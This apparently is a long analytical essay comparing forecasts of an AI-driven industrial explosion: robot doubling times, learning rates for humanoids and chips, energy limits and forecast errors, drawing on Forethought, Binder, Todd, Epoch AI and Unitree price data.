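Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the top speed of an industrial explosion. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in about a day, and rats take about six weeks. They conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter asked why evolution's record should limit what engineers could do, and one of the two withdrew the phrase "upper bound". The true top speed could be higher, because engineers might outdo evolution, or lower, because fruit flies cannot rebuild an economy.

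Davidson and Hadshar use a short calculation to answer the objection that Earth would fill up with robots before they became that good. Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and a human body uses 100 watts, so 5% of the sunlight could run 10^14 humanoids as efficient as people, or roughly 12,000 for each person alive. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, which leaves room for nine orders of magnitude of growth. The doubling time starts at a year and falls tenfold for every one to five orders of magnitude of growth. If each tenfold fall takes five orders of magnitude, the final doubling time is a few days. If it takes three, the final doubling time is a few hours, and if it takes one, less than a second.

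At ten doublings per halving, the upper end of three of the borrowed ranges, the final doubling time would be about 46 days. That is slightly slower than rats, so on the most pessimistic figures in Forethought's table, the robots would fill the planet without ever doubling as fast as either animal.

A more basic problem is that the calculation takes the one-year doubling time from all manufacturing capital but the number of doublings from humanoids alone. At $100,000 each, 100,000 humanoids are worth $10 billion, about 0.2% of the capital in American manufacturing. Such a small stock can double much faster than once a year for a while, because car and electronics factories can switch to making robots. Those early doublings do little to make the rest of the machinery cheaper. Also, most of the robots counted are companions and demonstration models. The count includes 53,000 robots for social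 interaction, 27,000 units of SoftBank's Pepper and 19,000 of its smaller Nao, and making them teaches little about building a factory.

Epoch AI calls the humanoid stock a "tiny, anomalous base" and counts 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones. Starting from those 49 million, the stock could grow two-million-fold. The possible increase is smaller still if the relevant stock is all machines, which is what the one-year figure describes. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and if energy use grows in proportion to the machine stock, the number of machines can grow by no more than that. The table applies their method to each starting point.

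| Doublings per halving | 10^9-fold growth (humanoids) | 2 million-fold (wheeled robots and drones) | 10,000-fold (all machines, high energy limit) | 1,000-fold (all machines, low energy limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 15 seconds | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 3 days | 17 days | 37 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 20 days | 58 days | 92 days |
| 10 | 46 days | 85 days | 145 days | 183 days |

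With all machines as the base, the result at three doublings per halving is two and a half to five weeks, which fits the "weeks" in Davidson and Hadshar's "days or weeks" but not the "days". At five doublings it is two to three months. They mention the underlying effect, which is that an industrial explosion that begins closer to Earth's capacity has less time to accelerate. Machines that used less energy for the same work would raise the limit, but their calculation already assumes some of this by giving humanoids the efficiency of a human body. None of these figures includes build times, which would lengthen the shortest figures most.

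### Capital that learns more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar caution that their calculation ignores factories, other machines and infrastructure. If one of these got cheaper more slowly than robots, and nothing could replace it, it would hold back everything else.

Binder's results suggest that this is a serious problem. In his fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, while construction is 19.5% and machinery 17.1%. Making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time only from 0.88 to 0.82 years. Once robots are reasonably cheap, a steep learning curve for humanoids would therefore speed up an industrial explosion very little by itself. The learning rates for buildings, machine tools and metal matter much more, but the note's table has no row for construction.

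Binder applied his method to American input-output tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since. Output grew roughly eightfold over those seven decades, so a rule that the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of output would have predicted a doubling. Binder attributes the fall to firms replacing workers with machinery, so that each unit of output needed more capital even as it became cheaper in dollars.

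The finding does not show that capital will keep getting harder to reproduce, because firms had little reason to save capital while labour was expensive. AI-run firms would have a very strong reason to save it.

### Would smarter AI learn faster?

A commenter argued that Wright's law should be steeper for superintelligent AI, which could learn more from each unit and would need fewer experiments. One of the two authors replied that greater intelligence would produce a one-time gain without changing the slope. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, doublings would take a month at 10 billion robots instead of at 100 billion.

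These views give different results if, with human learning, the doubling time halves every three doublings of the stock. If AI learns ten times as much from each new machine, the first doubling adds experience equal to ten times the original stock, which makes total experience 11 times as large. The whole series of doublings then takes about 2.9 years instead of 4.8. If the experience exponent doubles instead, the series takes nearly the same time, 2.7 years. The top speeds differ much more. After a thousandfold expansion, the doubling time is 36 days with human learning, 17 days with ten times the learning per machine and under four days with the doubled exponent.

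The commenter pressed the point with the example of ten-year-olds running a robot company, arguing that they would surely not just lag a skilled company by a fixed factor. The reply was that the children might stop improving early because they could not make a working robot at all, and that human learning curves could similarly level off where AI would keep improving. The commenter countered that modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures, so an advantage in learning can keep growing.

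By the end, the author allowed that AI might discover better ways of learning, as people did with the scientific method, and that many such gains in a row could look like a steeper curve. Whether AI can learn faster than people depends on why each halving of cost takes so much more experience than the last. AI faces the same slope as people if improvements inherently take more work as a technology becomes more complex, but it may not if people just get worse at handling complexity. Wright's law data come entirely from human industries, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. The note assumes AI that matches but does not exceed top human experts, so its numbers are closer to the conservative side of this argument.

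### Energy payback

Another commenter thought solar power would limit the first doubling. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so a factory running on panels would need at least a year to power a copy of itself. A study of a wind turbine in Brazil found that it took about half a year to generate the energy used to make it. Neither figure includes storage for nights and calm weather. Aluminium smelters and chip factories need that storage because they cannot stop for long.

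Compounding makes the limit somewhat looser than the commenter suggested. New panels help make more panels before they have paid back the energy used to make them, so a payback time of one to four years allows a doubling in 0.7 to 2.8 years. But the panels also have to power the production of everything else. A third commenter estimated that this makes the doubling time of the whole system about twice the panels' payback time.

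Replies argued that the objection applies to present solar panels but not necessarily to future ones. Duckweed, a small floating plant, also runs on sunlight and can double in a day or two, so no physical law sets the limit at a year. Fusion might also avoid the problem. The original commenter largely agreed, but pointed out that panels are already fairly close to their maximum efficiency, so most further gains must come from using less energy to make them. Panels that are too thin would also break in a storm.

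Binder calculates that an economy with round-the-clock factories would double in 1.5 years on solar power and four-hour batteries at the prices he expects in 2030, compared with 1.4 years on nuclear power and 0.88 years on today's mostly fossil energy. Energy payback thus adds several months to the first doubling, and the larger uncertainty is how quickly the payback time would fall. Solar panels have a learning rate of about 28% in dollars, but that includes savings on wages, finance and profit margins, which do not reduce the energy needed to make a panel.

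### The 2026 update

Davidson returned to the subject with his colleague, the philosopher Will MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast. They discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources might set, rename the later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing", and argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

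One reason for that last claim is that the software loop accelerates only if the return to software research exceeds 1, which Davidson considers about 60% likely. But machines multiply even without improving, so any learning speeds up their growth.

Doubling every week requires much larger cost reductions than acceleration alone. Starting from a one-year doubling time, costs would have to fall 52-fold. To achieve this within a 1,000- to 10,000-fold expansion, they would have to halve every 1.7 to 2.3 doublings, a learning rate between 33% and 26%. Starting from four months, the fast end of Binder's range, halving every 2.4 to 3.2 doublings would be enough. Both calculations ignore build times. If new factories still took three months on average to start producing, costs would have to fall about 430,000-fold to reach weekly doubling. If that delay also shrank to a week, they would have to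 fall about 100-fold. Weekly doubling therefore depends at least as much on how quickly robots can build factories as on how far factory costs fall.

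## Robot forecasts that assume a fixed learning rate

Davidson and Hadshar used a range of learning rates because they found no reliable cost record for robots. Other forecasters choose a single rate or leave learning out. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) uses a 20% rate taken from solar panels. *Android Dreams* (2025), a fictional scenario by a former worker on Tesla's Optimus robot, uses the same rate and ends with robots producing half of world output by 2045. Sam Korus's *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (2017), written for ARK Invest, estimates a rate of about 50% for industrial robots. Two 2026 models, by Binder and Epoch AI, have no learning rate.

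| Forecast | Learning rate | Basis | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 20% | Solar panels | $100,000 each, about 10,000 humanoids a year | $10,000 each after a thousandfold rise in yearly production |
| *Android Dreams* | 20% | Wright's law, which it equates with a 20% fall | No price or volume for a whole robot | A harmonic drive, one type of joint gear, falls from $250 to $100 |
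| Korus | About 50% | ARK Invest's price and production history | 380,000 industrial robots sold in 2017 | Under $11,000 each and 3.4 million sold in 2025 |
| Binder | None | American input-output tables for 2017, with technology frozen | $30,000 a robot | Physical output doubles about once a year |
| Epoch AI | None | Growth trends, wartime expansions, factory build times, parts supply | 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, after a surge in demand |

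### Todd's path to a $2,000 robot

Ten doublings at a 20% learning rate reduce the price to 11% of the original, which Todd rounds to $10,000. He counts doublings of yearly production, although Wright's law is based on cumulative output. The difference matters little here because so few humanoids existed at the start. If cumulative output grew 500-fold while yearly production grew 1,000-fold, the price would be about $13,000.

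The choice of learning rate matters much more. Todd cites estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries and calls 20% a reasonable middle point. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a robot would cost $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%.

Todd then estimates the cost from materials. A car costs roughly $10,000 to make and a humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials, so a robot might eventually cost $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control stay expensive. Extending the 20% learning curve to a billion robots a year, the demand he expects, gives a similar $2,500. But this agreement depends on the learning rate, since the curve gives $6,700 at 15% and $840 at 25%.

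Hardware is also only part of the cost of robot labour. A $10,000 robot that works nonstop for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd doubles that to allow for maintenance and adds 3 cents for electricity. He estimates that running the AI could cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but expects this to fall threefold a year, to about a cent after six years. At $10 an hour, the AI would cost more than even a $100,000 robot, so a steeper learning curve for hardware would save little in the first years.

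Todd thinks converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, which at half the manufacturing efficiency would be roughly 840 million 80-kilogram robots. Raising annual output from 10,000 to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year. The fastest wartime expansion Epoch AI lists is American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, which grew 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, the same increase in robot output would take seven and a half years. Without car factories, Todd estimates it would take 17 years of yearly doubling. He guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up the expansion two- to tenfold. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up* expected a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. A commenter under Todd's newsletter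 thought scaling would take 20 years, because robots need far more precise parts than cars and suppliers would have to grow first.

### Parts that already have a long history

The commenter's point about suppliers also affects the price forecast. Like steel and cement, some humanoid parts have already been made in such large quantities that a surge in robot production would barely lower their cost. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of that output.

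Reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into strength, fall in between. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six. Making ten million humanoids a year would raise yearly reducer output about 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings, while humanoid production would double nearly ten times. At a 20% learning rate, reducers would still cost 38% of their original price, compared with about 12% if the same rate were applied to the number of humanoids. A forecast that uses one rate for the whole robot therefore overstates the fall in cost for any part with a large existing market.

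The harmonic drive in *Android Dreams* is a similar case. A fall from $250 to $100 at a 20% learning rate takes 4.1 doublings, or a 17-fold increase in cumulative output, and Epoch AI estimates that makers already produce about 12 million of these gears a year. The scenario also includes a one-time saving unrelated to learning. It puts actuators, the motorised joints, at 30% to 50% of a robot's cost, and human labour at about 60% of the cost of making actuators, so free labour would cut the robot's cost by 18% to 30%.

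Parts supply also limits volume. Epoch AI calculates that current reducer output could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went into a robot. It thinks a surge in demand could raise that output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Its forecast assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build robots.

Binder assumes that AI can do both cognitive and physical work, and expects yearly robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. He needs no learning rate because robots and computer chips make up such a small part of the economy he models that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth much. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. He describes his estimate as conservative partly because it ignores the savings from larger production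 runs, although it also ignores the rising cost of mining poorer ores.

### The 50% estimate from ARK Invest

Korus's estimate is the steepest of the group and, without ARK Invest's raw data, the hardest to check. He reports that industrial robot prices fell by roughly half in the decade before 2017 while manufacturers' gross margins stayed fairly stable, which suggests that costs fell about as much as prices. At a 50% learning rate, that drop corresponds to about one doubling of cumulative output, so applying the rate over ten doublings extrapolates far beyond that decade.

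The forecast also assumes that more output lowers the price and that lower prices raise sales, as they did in the 2010s. The price history alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

Korus forecast sales of 3.4 million robots in 2025, but the consulting firm Deloitte reports that sales have stayed at about 500,000 a year since 2021. Growth from 380,000 to 3.4 million a year would have added about 12.6 million robots between 2018 and 2025, about three times what the industry made. Testing the 50% learning rate against 2025 prices therefore requires correcting for this shortfall in output.

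Korus's forecast of $11,000 was also less than half the roughly $24,000 that the Boston Consulting Group expected. The consultants thought material costs would eventually stop prices from falling. Korus replied that 3D printing could cut the materials in a robot by up to 75%.

### Yearly price falls and learning rates

The best-known figure for humanoids comes from Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024), which estimated that manufacturing costs fell 40% in a year, from between $50,000 and $250,000 per robot to between $30,000 and $150,000. Its analysts had expected a drop of 15% to 20%. They credit cheaper components, more suppliers, and better designs and manufacturing methods. The ranges cover basic to state-of-the-art models, so they do not track the cost of a single product.

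Turning a yearly fall d into a learning rate requires n, the number of times cumulative output doubled that year:

learning rate = 1 − (1 − d)^(1/n)

| Doublings of cumulative output in the year | Learning rate if cost fell 40% | Learning rate if cost fell 15–20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 28–36% |
| 1 | 40% | 15–20% |
| 2 | 23% | 8–11% |
| 3 | 16% | 5–7% |

Goldman Sachs gives no output figures, so the 40% fall in costs it reports could reflect any learning curve from ordinary to very steep. Epoch AI estimates that humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. If cumulative output grew at the same pace, the 40% fall would imply a learning rate of about 23%, and the fall Goldman's analysts originally expected would imply about 10%.

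Forethought restates the 40% as a doubling of efficiency every 1.4 years, which is a calendar-time rate.

The consulting firm Bain also forecasts costs by date. Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* reports that Bain expects production costs to fall 60% to 70% by 2035, from $40,000–50,000 to $10,000–20,000. The implied learning rate would be 13% to 17% if cumulative output grew 100-fold over that period, and 9% to 11% if it grew 1,000-fold.

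### Unitree's prices

The Chinese company Unitree went public in 2026 and had to disclose its sales and prices, so its learning rate can be calculated. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives the sales and prices for 2023 and 2024, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives the total of 5,632 humanoids sold by the end of 2025. The 2025 price is humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan, from Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*, divided by the number sold that year.

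| Year | Humanoids sold | Total sold to date | Average price | Fall in price over the year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | About 600,000 yuan | | |
| 2024 | 410 | 415 | 260,700 yuan | 57% | 12% |
| 2025 | About 5,200 | 5,632 | About 166,000 yuan | 36% | 11% |

Prices fell much less in 2025 than in 2024, but the implied learning rate, the price fall per doubling of cumulative sales, was about the same. Cumulative sales doubled 6.4 times in 2024 and 3.8 times in 2025.

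Neither rate is reliable, partly because the product changed. In 2023 Unitree sold only the full-size H1. It added the medium-sized G1 in 2024 and the compact R1 in 2025, so some of the fall in price comes from selling smaller robots. But the company's gross margin rose from 44% in 2022 to 59% in the first three quarters of 2025, so its costs fell faster than its prices. If humanoid margins rose as much, the learning rate for cost would be about 15%.

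The estimate depends even more on which units are counted. The 12% figure assumes that Unitree learned only from its own humanoids, but the company also sold 33,294 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025 and buys from suppliers who serve the whole industry. If the relevant total is the industry's cumulative output, and that doubled every six months, there were four doublings in the two years instead of ten. The same price history then gives a learning rate of 27%.

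### Humanoid prices and shipments in 2026

Current prices vary so much that no single starting price is obviously right. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in March that most commercial humanoids cost between $20,000 and $120,000, and that advanced industrial models cost more than $250,000. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* lists the G1 from about $12,000 and the R1 Air from about $4,300, while comparable foreign robots cost from $30,000 to over $130,000.

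Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of them. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports the estimate from IDC, a market-research firm. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes an industry official who gives the highest count.

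| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 by Chinese companies |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 by China |

Counts differ even for a single company. IDC counts about 8,600 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, in those six months, while Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives 9,700, citing Counterpoint. Different definitions probably explain some of the disagreement. Unitree's totals, for example, exclude two-armed robots on wheels. A twofold error in output changes the number of doublings by one, which makes little difference over ten doublings but can change the learning rate calculated from a single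 year by several percentage points.

All the counts show rapid growth. Counterpoint puts humanoid shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025 was 16,000. Most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, and Unitree's main humanoid customers are universities and research institutes. These prices are therefore for research and entertainment robots. A robot that could do a full range of factory work might need better hands, stronger joints and longer-lasting parts, and cost more.

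### A thousandfold expansion at three rates

Suppose manufacturers have made 100,000 robots and sell them at $100,000 each, and cumulative output then grows to 100 million, which is 9.97 doublings. The payback times use Forethought's estimate that a robot does $240,000 of work a year, and the last column divides the price by Todd's figure of 80 kilograms per robot.

| Learning rate | Price at 100 million robots | Payback time | Price per kilogram |
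|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $25,000 | 38 days | $310 |
| 20% | $11,000 | 16 days | $135 |
| 50% | $100 | 3.7 hours | $1.25 |

Before the expansion, the payback time is five months.

The $100 robot is physically implausible at anything near current material prices. At 80 kilograms, it would cost $1.25 a kilogram. By Todd's figures, a car costs about $7 a kilogram to make, even after a century of mass production. If 3D printing removed three quarters of the robot's material, as Korus hoped, the remaining 20 kilograms would still have to cost only $5 each. A humanoid also has 20 to 40 reducers, so spending the whole $100 on them would allow only $2.50 to $5 for each and leave nothing for motors, batteries or a computer. At the 0.3 kilowatts Todd gives for Optimus, the robot would use more than $100 of electricity within five months.

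Adding a minimum cost for materials fixes the worst of this. Suppose $2,000 of the price can never fall, and learning applies only to the other $98,000. The 50% curve then ends at $2,100 instead of $100, while the 20% curve ends at $12,600 and the 13% curve at $26,500. The floor matters most at steep learning rates. At 50%, it makes up more than half of the price after six doublings, so further learning saves little.

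Prices of $25,000 and $11,000 are both plausible. Unitree's average price is already about $25,000, and $11,000 is close to what a car costs to make. But factory build times would again keep the robot stock from doubling that fast. Epoch AI estimates that building a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years elsewhere.

The value of a robot's work would fall below $240,000 a year as more robots were built. At that rate, 100 million robots would do $24 trillion of work a year, about half of what the world pays its workers. Each would replace six people, so together they would add the labour of 600 million workers to the market and push down wages for manual work. If a robot's work were worth a tenth as much, the robot would pay for itself in about a year at a learning rate of 13%, five months at 20% and a day and a half at 50%.

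The starting price affects the forecast as much as the lower learning rates do. If a capable robot initially cost $25,000, as Unitree's average model does, a thousandfold expansion would reduce the price to $6,200 at a 13% learning rate and $2,700 at 20%. The fourfold difference in starting price is as large as the reduction from that expansion at 13%.

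## The assumptions on one scale

The chip models use assumptions about returns to research, while the robot models use learning rates or leave learning out. The table converts both to the number of times cumulative output must double for cost to halve.

| Model | What lowers cost | Parameter | Doublings per halving | Source | Ceiling | Penalty for fast expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (chips) | Cumulative research | Return of 5.2 | 1.2 to 2.5 | Research spending and GPU prices | Physical limit on FLOP per dollar | Extra research partly duplicates itself (λ = 0.7) |
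| *GATE* (chips) | Yearly research spending | λ = 0.14, return of 5.2 | 1.2 to 2.5 at the start | A chess program and Davidson's return | Chips 100,000 times better than at the start | Steep rise in the price of computing |
| Forethought (robots) | Robots built | 1 to 5 doublings per halving | 1 to 5 | Cost and research data from other industries | Energy supply | None on the learning curve |
| Todd (robots) | Robots built | 20% learning rate | 3.1 | Solar panels | Materials, about $2,000 a robot | None |
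| Korus (industrial robots) | Robots built | 50% learning rate | 1 | ARK Invest's price history | None | None |
| Binder (whole economy) | Nothing | Frozen technology | Cost never halves | Input-output tables | None | One-month delay for equipment, six for buildings |
| Epoch AI (robots) | Not modelled | Growth of output only | No cost forecast | Past surges in production | Supply of parts | Factory build times |

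### From research returns to learning rates

Neither chip model counts units, so their entries in the fourth column come from the GPU price trend that both models match. These entries assume that the total computing power shipped doubled every one to two years.

The conversion also depends on how fast research grows relative to output. Davidson's estimate is based on cumulative research growing 5.4% a year, about 8% as fast as computing power that doubles every year. The next table keeps the return at 5.2 and changes only that ratio.

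| Growth of research relative to growth of output | Doublings per halving | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 13% |
| 8% (past trend, if computing power doubled every year) | 2.5 | 25% |
| 16% (past trend, if it doubled every two years) | 1.2 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 100% (Forethought's assumption for robots) | 0.2 | 97% |

If chip factories expanded twice as fast while chip design continued at its old pace, the ratio would fall from 8% to 4% and the learning rate from 25% to 13%. If AI sped up research while factories grew at their old pace, the learning rate would rise instead. A modeller can therefore apply a learning rate from chip history to a takeoff or an industrial explosion only by assuming that research and output speed up by the same factor. Forethought's assumption gives an ordinary learning rate only with the whole economy's much lower return.

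Recent prices make even the past trend uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. That pace is consistent with a return of 5.2 if cumulative research grew 7.7% a year. It would imply a learning rate of 33% if the computing power shipped doubled every year, and 22% if it tripled. The estimate covers only twelve quarters and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so part of the gain may come from buyers switching to newer chips.

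### Starting speed and learning rate

All the times in a robot forecast are proportional to the first doubling time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year, so if it took two, every figure would double.

| Doublings per halving | Years to grow 8-fold (3 doublings) | Years to grow 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | Years to grow a million-fold (20 doublings) | Doubling time after ten doublings |
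|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9 hours |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 36 days |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 6 months |

Over three doublings, the learning rate changes the total time by at most a year, so it matters less than whether the first doubling takes one year or two. Over twenty doublings, the slowest schedule takes more than five times as long as the fastest, and their final doubling times differ by a much larger factor.

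The starting growth rate of FLOP per dollar plays the same role in the chip models. With constant research spending, *GATE's* current defaults make chips about 11 times better in ten years. Changing only the starting rate, to the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, makes them about 26 times better, which is slightly more than the model gets from multiplying the research budget by ten.

The length of a takeoff depends as much on how far effective compute has to grow as on how fast it grows. Davidson thinks that training AI to do all cognitive tasks could take anywhere from ten times to 100 million times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. His simplified calculation without AI automation gives about eight years for a 10,000-fold gap and two to three years for a 100-fold gap. That difference is much larger than the year and a half between the takeoffs at his lowest and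 highest hardware returns.

### Ceilings and expansion penalties

A limit on how much chips can improve works like a declining learning rate. In *GATE*, chips halfway to their limit improve by about 12% a year if research spending stays constant. If computing power still doubled every year, each halving of cost would then take 5.8 doublings, up from 2.5 at the start.

The model also limits total computing because chips give off heat. It caps that heat at 1% of the energy Earth radiates each year, which allows about 2 × 10^38 operations a year at the best efficiency Epoch AI expects from silicon. The ceiling on chip efficiency would slow growth long before computing reached that limit. Even if each dollar bought the maximum of 10^23 operations a year, replacing the 30% of chips that wear out annually would cost $600 trillion at the limit, more than five times current world output.

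Davidson also caps hardware research spending at 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion a year. Spending that started at $80 billion and grew 17% a year would reach the cap in about 15 years, which is too late to affect a three-year takeoff but could end the acceleration in a slow one.

Expansion penalties can matter more than ceilings in an industrial explosion. Besides its steep penalty for chips, *GATE* has a milder one for ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. Adding as much capital in a year as already exists raises its unit price by half, and adding twice that amount doubles it. Epoch AI based this milder penalty partly on a 2005 study of the British economy from 1970 to 2000.

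Suppose the number of machines doubles every year, and growth has to speed up until the number doubles every week. If a model includes a penalty for faster growth, speeding up raises costs, so learning has to lower them by more than it would without the penalty.

| Penalty | Fall in cost needed | Doublings of cumulative output needed, at three per halving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52-fold | 17 |
| *GATE's* penalty for ordinary capital | 740-fold | 29 |
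| *GATE's* penalty for chips | 920,000-fold | 59 |

Forethought's energy limits allow only about 10 to 13 doublings of the whole machine stock. Reaching weekly doubling within that number would require a learning rate of 39% to 48% with the penalty for ordinary capital, or 26% to 33% with no penalty. With the penalty for chips, even a 50% learning rate would be too low. These penalties are very uncertain at such speeds, because British capital grew by only a few percent a year in the period used for the estimate, and nobody has measured what it costs to add 36 times the existing stock in a year.

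### Costs that learn at different rates

A single learning rate also hides differences between the parts of a product. Suppose half of a robot's cost halves with every doubling of cumulative output and the other half only with every fifth. After n doublings, the remaining cost is

0.5 × 2^(−n) + 0.5 × 2^(−n/5)

| Doublings | Fast half | Slow half | Total cost left | Slow half's share of the total | Fall during the latest doubling |
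|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | |
| 1 | 25% | 43.5% | 68.5% | 64% | 31% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 37.9% | 50.4% | 75% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 25% | 26.6% | 94% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 99.6% | 13% |

If all costs fell at the faster rate, ten doublings would reduce the total to 0.1% of its starting value. With half of the costs falling at the slower rate, the total would still be about 12.5% of its starting value, more than a hundred times as much. Nearly all of the remaining cost would be in the slow half, so the total would then fall only about as fast as that half does. Making the fast half free from the start would lower the final cost by less than half a percent.

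Extrapolating from the early record of such a product underestimates its later cost. Its first doubling shows a learning rate of 31%, and ten doublings at that rate would leave 2.3% of the original cost, less than a fifth of the true figure. Forecasts for a new kind of robot risk this error because only an early record exists. A minimum cost for materials, like the $2,000 in Todd's forecast, is the extreme case, in which part of the cost never falls.

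The arithmetic assumes that every robot needs the same parts in the same proportions, but designers can sometimes avoid an expensive part. Hands are the best current example. Epoch AI reports that the current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and that such complex hands could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. It also notes that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers by improving the software. If software can replace precise hands, robots may no longer need the slowest component.

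An industrial explosion would find it harder to do without buildings. Suppose construction makes up 19.5% of the cost of new machinery, the same as its share of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Suppose also that construction costs halve every ten doublings, while all other costs halve every doubling. After ten doublings, new machinery would cost about 10% as much as at the start, the same as if all costs had halved every three doublings. Over the next ten, its cost would only halve, whereas it would fall tenfold if all costs kept halving every three doublings.

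### How wrong learning-curve forecasts are

Lafond and colleagues measured the errors in Wright's law forecasts for 51 products. They fitted the curve to six years of data at a time, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Like Nagy and colleagues, they based the forecasts on the industries' actual later output, so the measured errors don't include errors in predicting output.

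Lafond and colleagues' estimates give some support to Forethought's range of one to five doublings per halving. Of their 51 products, 41 fall inside it, seven needed less than one doubling, and three needed more than five, with wind turbines the slowest at 14. The median learning rate was 34%, and 40 of the 51 exceeded the 20% that Todd assumes. This does not show that 20% is a cautious assumption for robots, because Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias. They drew their sample from published experience curves, many of them for chemicals and from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. They also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its records began, which raises the measured learning rate of slow-growing products such as milk.

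The expected size of a forecast error depends on two things:

variance of the error = σ² × [T + (future growth of ln N)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth of ln N)]

σ is the size of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost that the curve doesn't explain, T is the number of years ahead and N is cumulative output. The first term grows because each year brings new shocks. The second term comes from error in the estimated exponent, whose effect grows as the forecast extends further beyond the data. The observed errors were consistent with this theory after a further correction for shocks that carry over into the next year.

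For solar panels, σ is 0.145 and the record covers 40 yearly changes. If output keeps growing at its past rate, the 95% range for a ten-year forecast runs from about a third to about three times the predicted price. With only five yearly changes on record, as for a new product, the range widens to between about a sixth and about six times the predicted price.

An industrial explosion would enlarge the second term much more. The solar record gives a learning rate of 23%, with a range of 15% to 31% from uncertainty in the exponent. Over a billionfold expansion, the central estimate is a 2,600-fold fall in cost, and the 95% range runs from about 110-fold to 60,000-fold. Including the yearly shocks would widen that range further. If the first doubling took a year, an infinite series of doublings would take 3.2 years in total at the fast end and 6.8 years at the slow end. So even if robots followed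 exactly the same learning curve as solar panels, one of the best cost records available would still leave a twofold uncertainty in the schedule.

The formula also assumes that Wright's law is true. Lafond and colleagues say they checked whether the errors fit the model but did not test whether the relationship could be spurious. In about half of their series, a direct regression of cost on cumulative output gave a sign that the two might simply be trending together. They modelled yearly changes instead, but caution that this does not fully solve the problem when output grows so steadily. They also cite Funk and Magee (2015), who found that technologies can become substantially better before producers have built up much experience.

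### Nine orders of magnitude

Forethought's calculation for humanoids spans nine orders of magnitude, or 30 doublings. The table compares that with the growth in cumulative output in Lafond and colleagues' data. The last column gives the longest stretch over which they could have tested a forecast, given the six years of data each forecast needs and the 20-year limit.

| Product | Growth over the whole record (orders of magnitude) | Longest forecast tested (orders of magnitude) |
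|---|---|---|
| DRAM memory chips | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Transistors | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Solar panels | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Hard disk drives | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Laser diodes | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Wind turbines | 2.8 | 2.0 |
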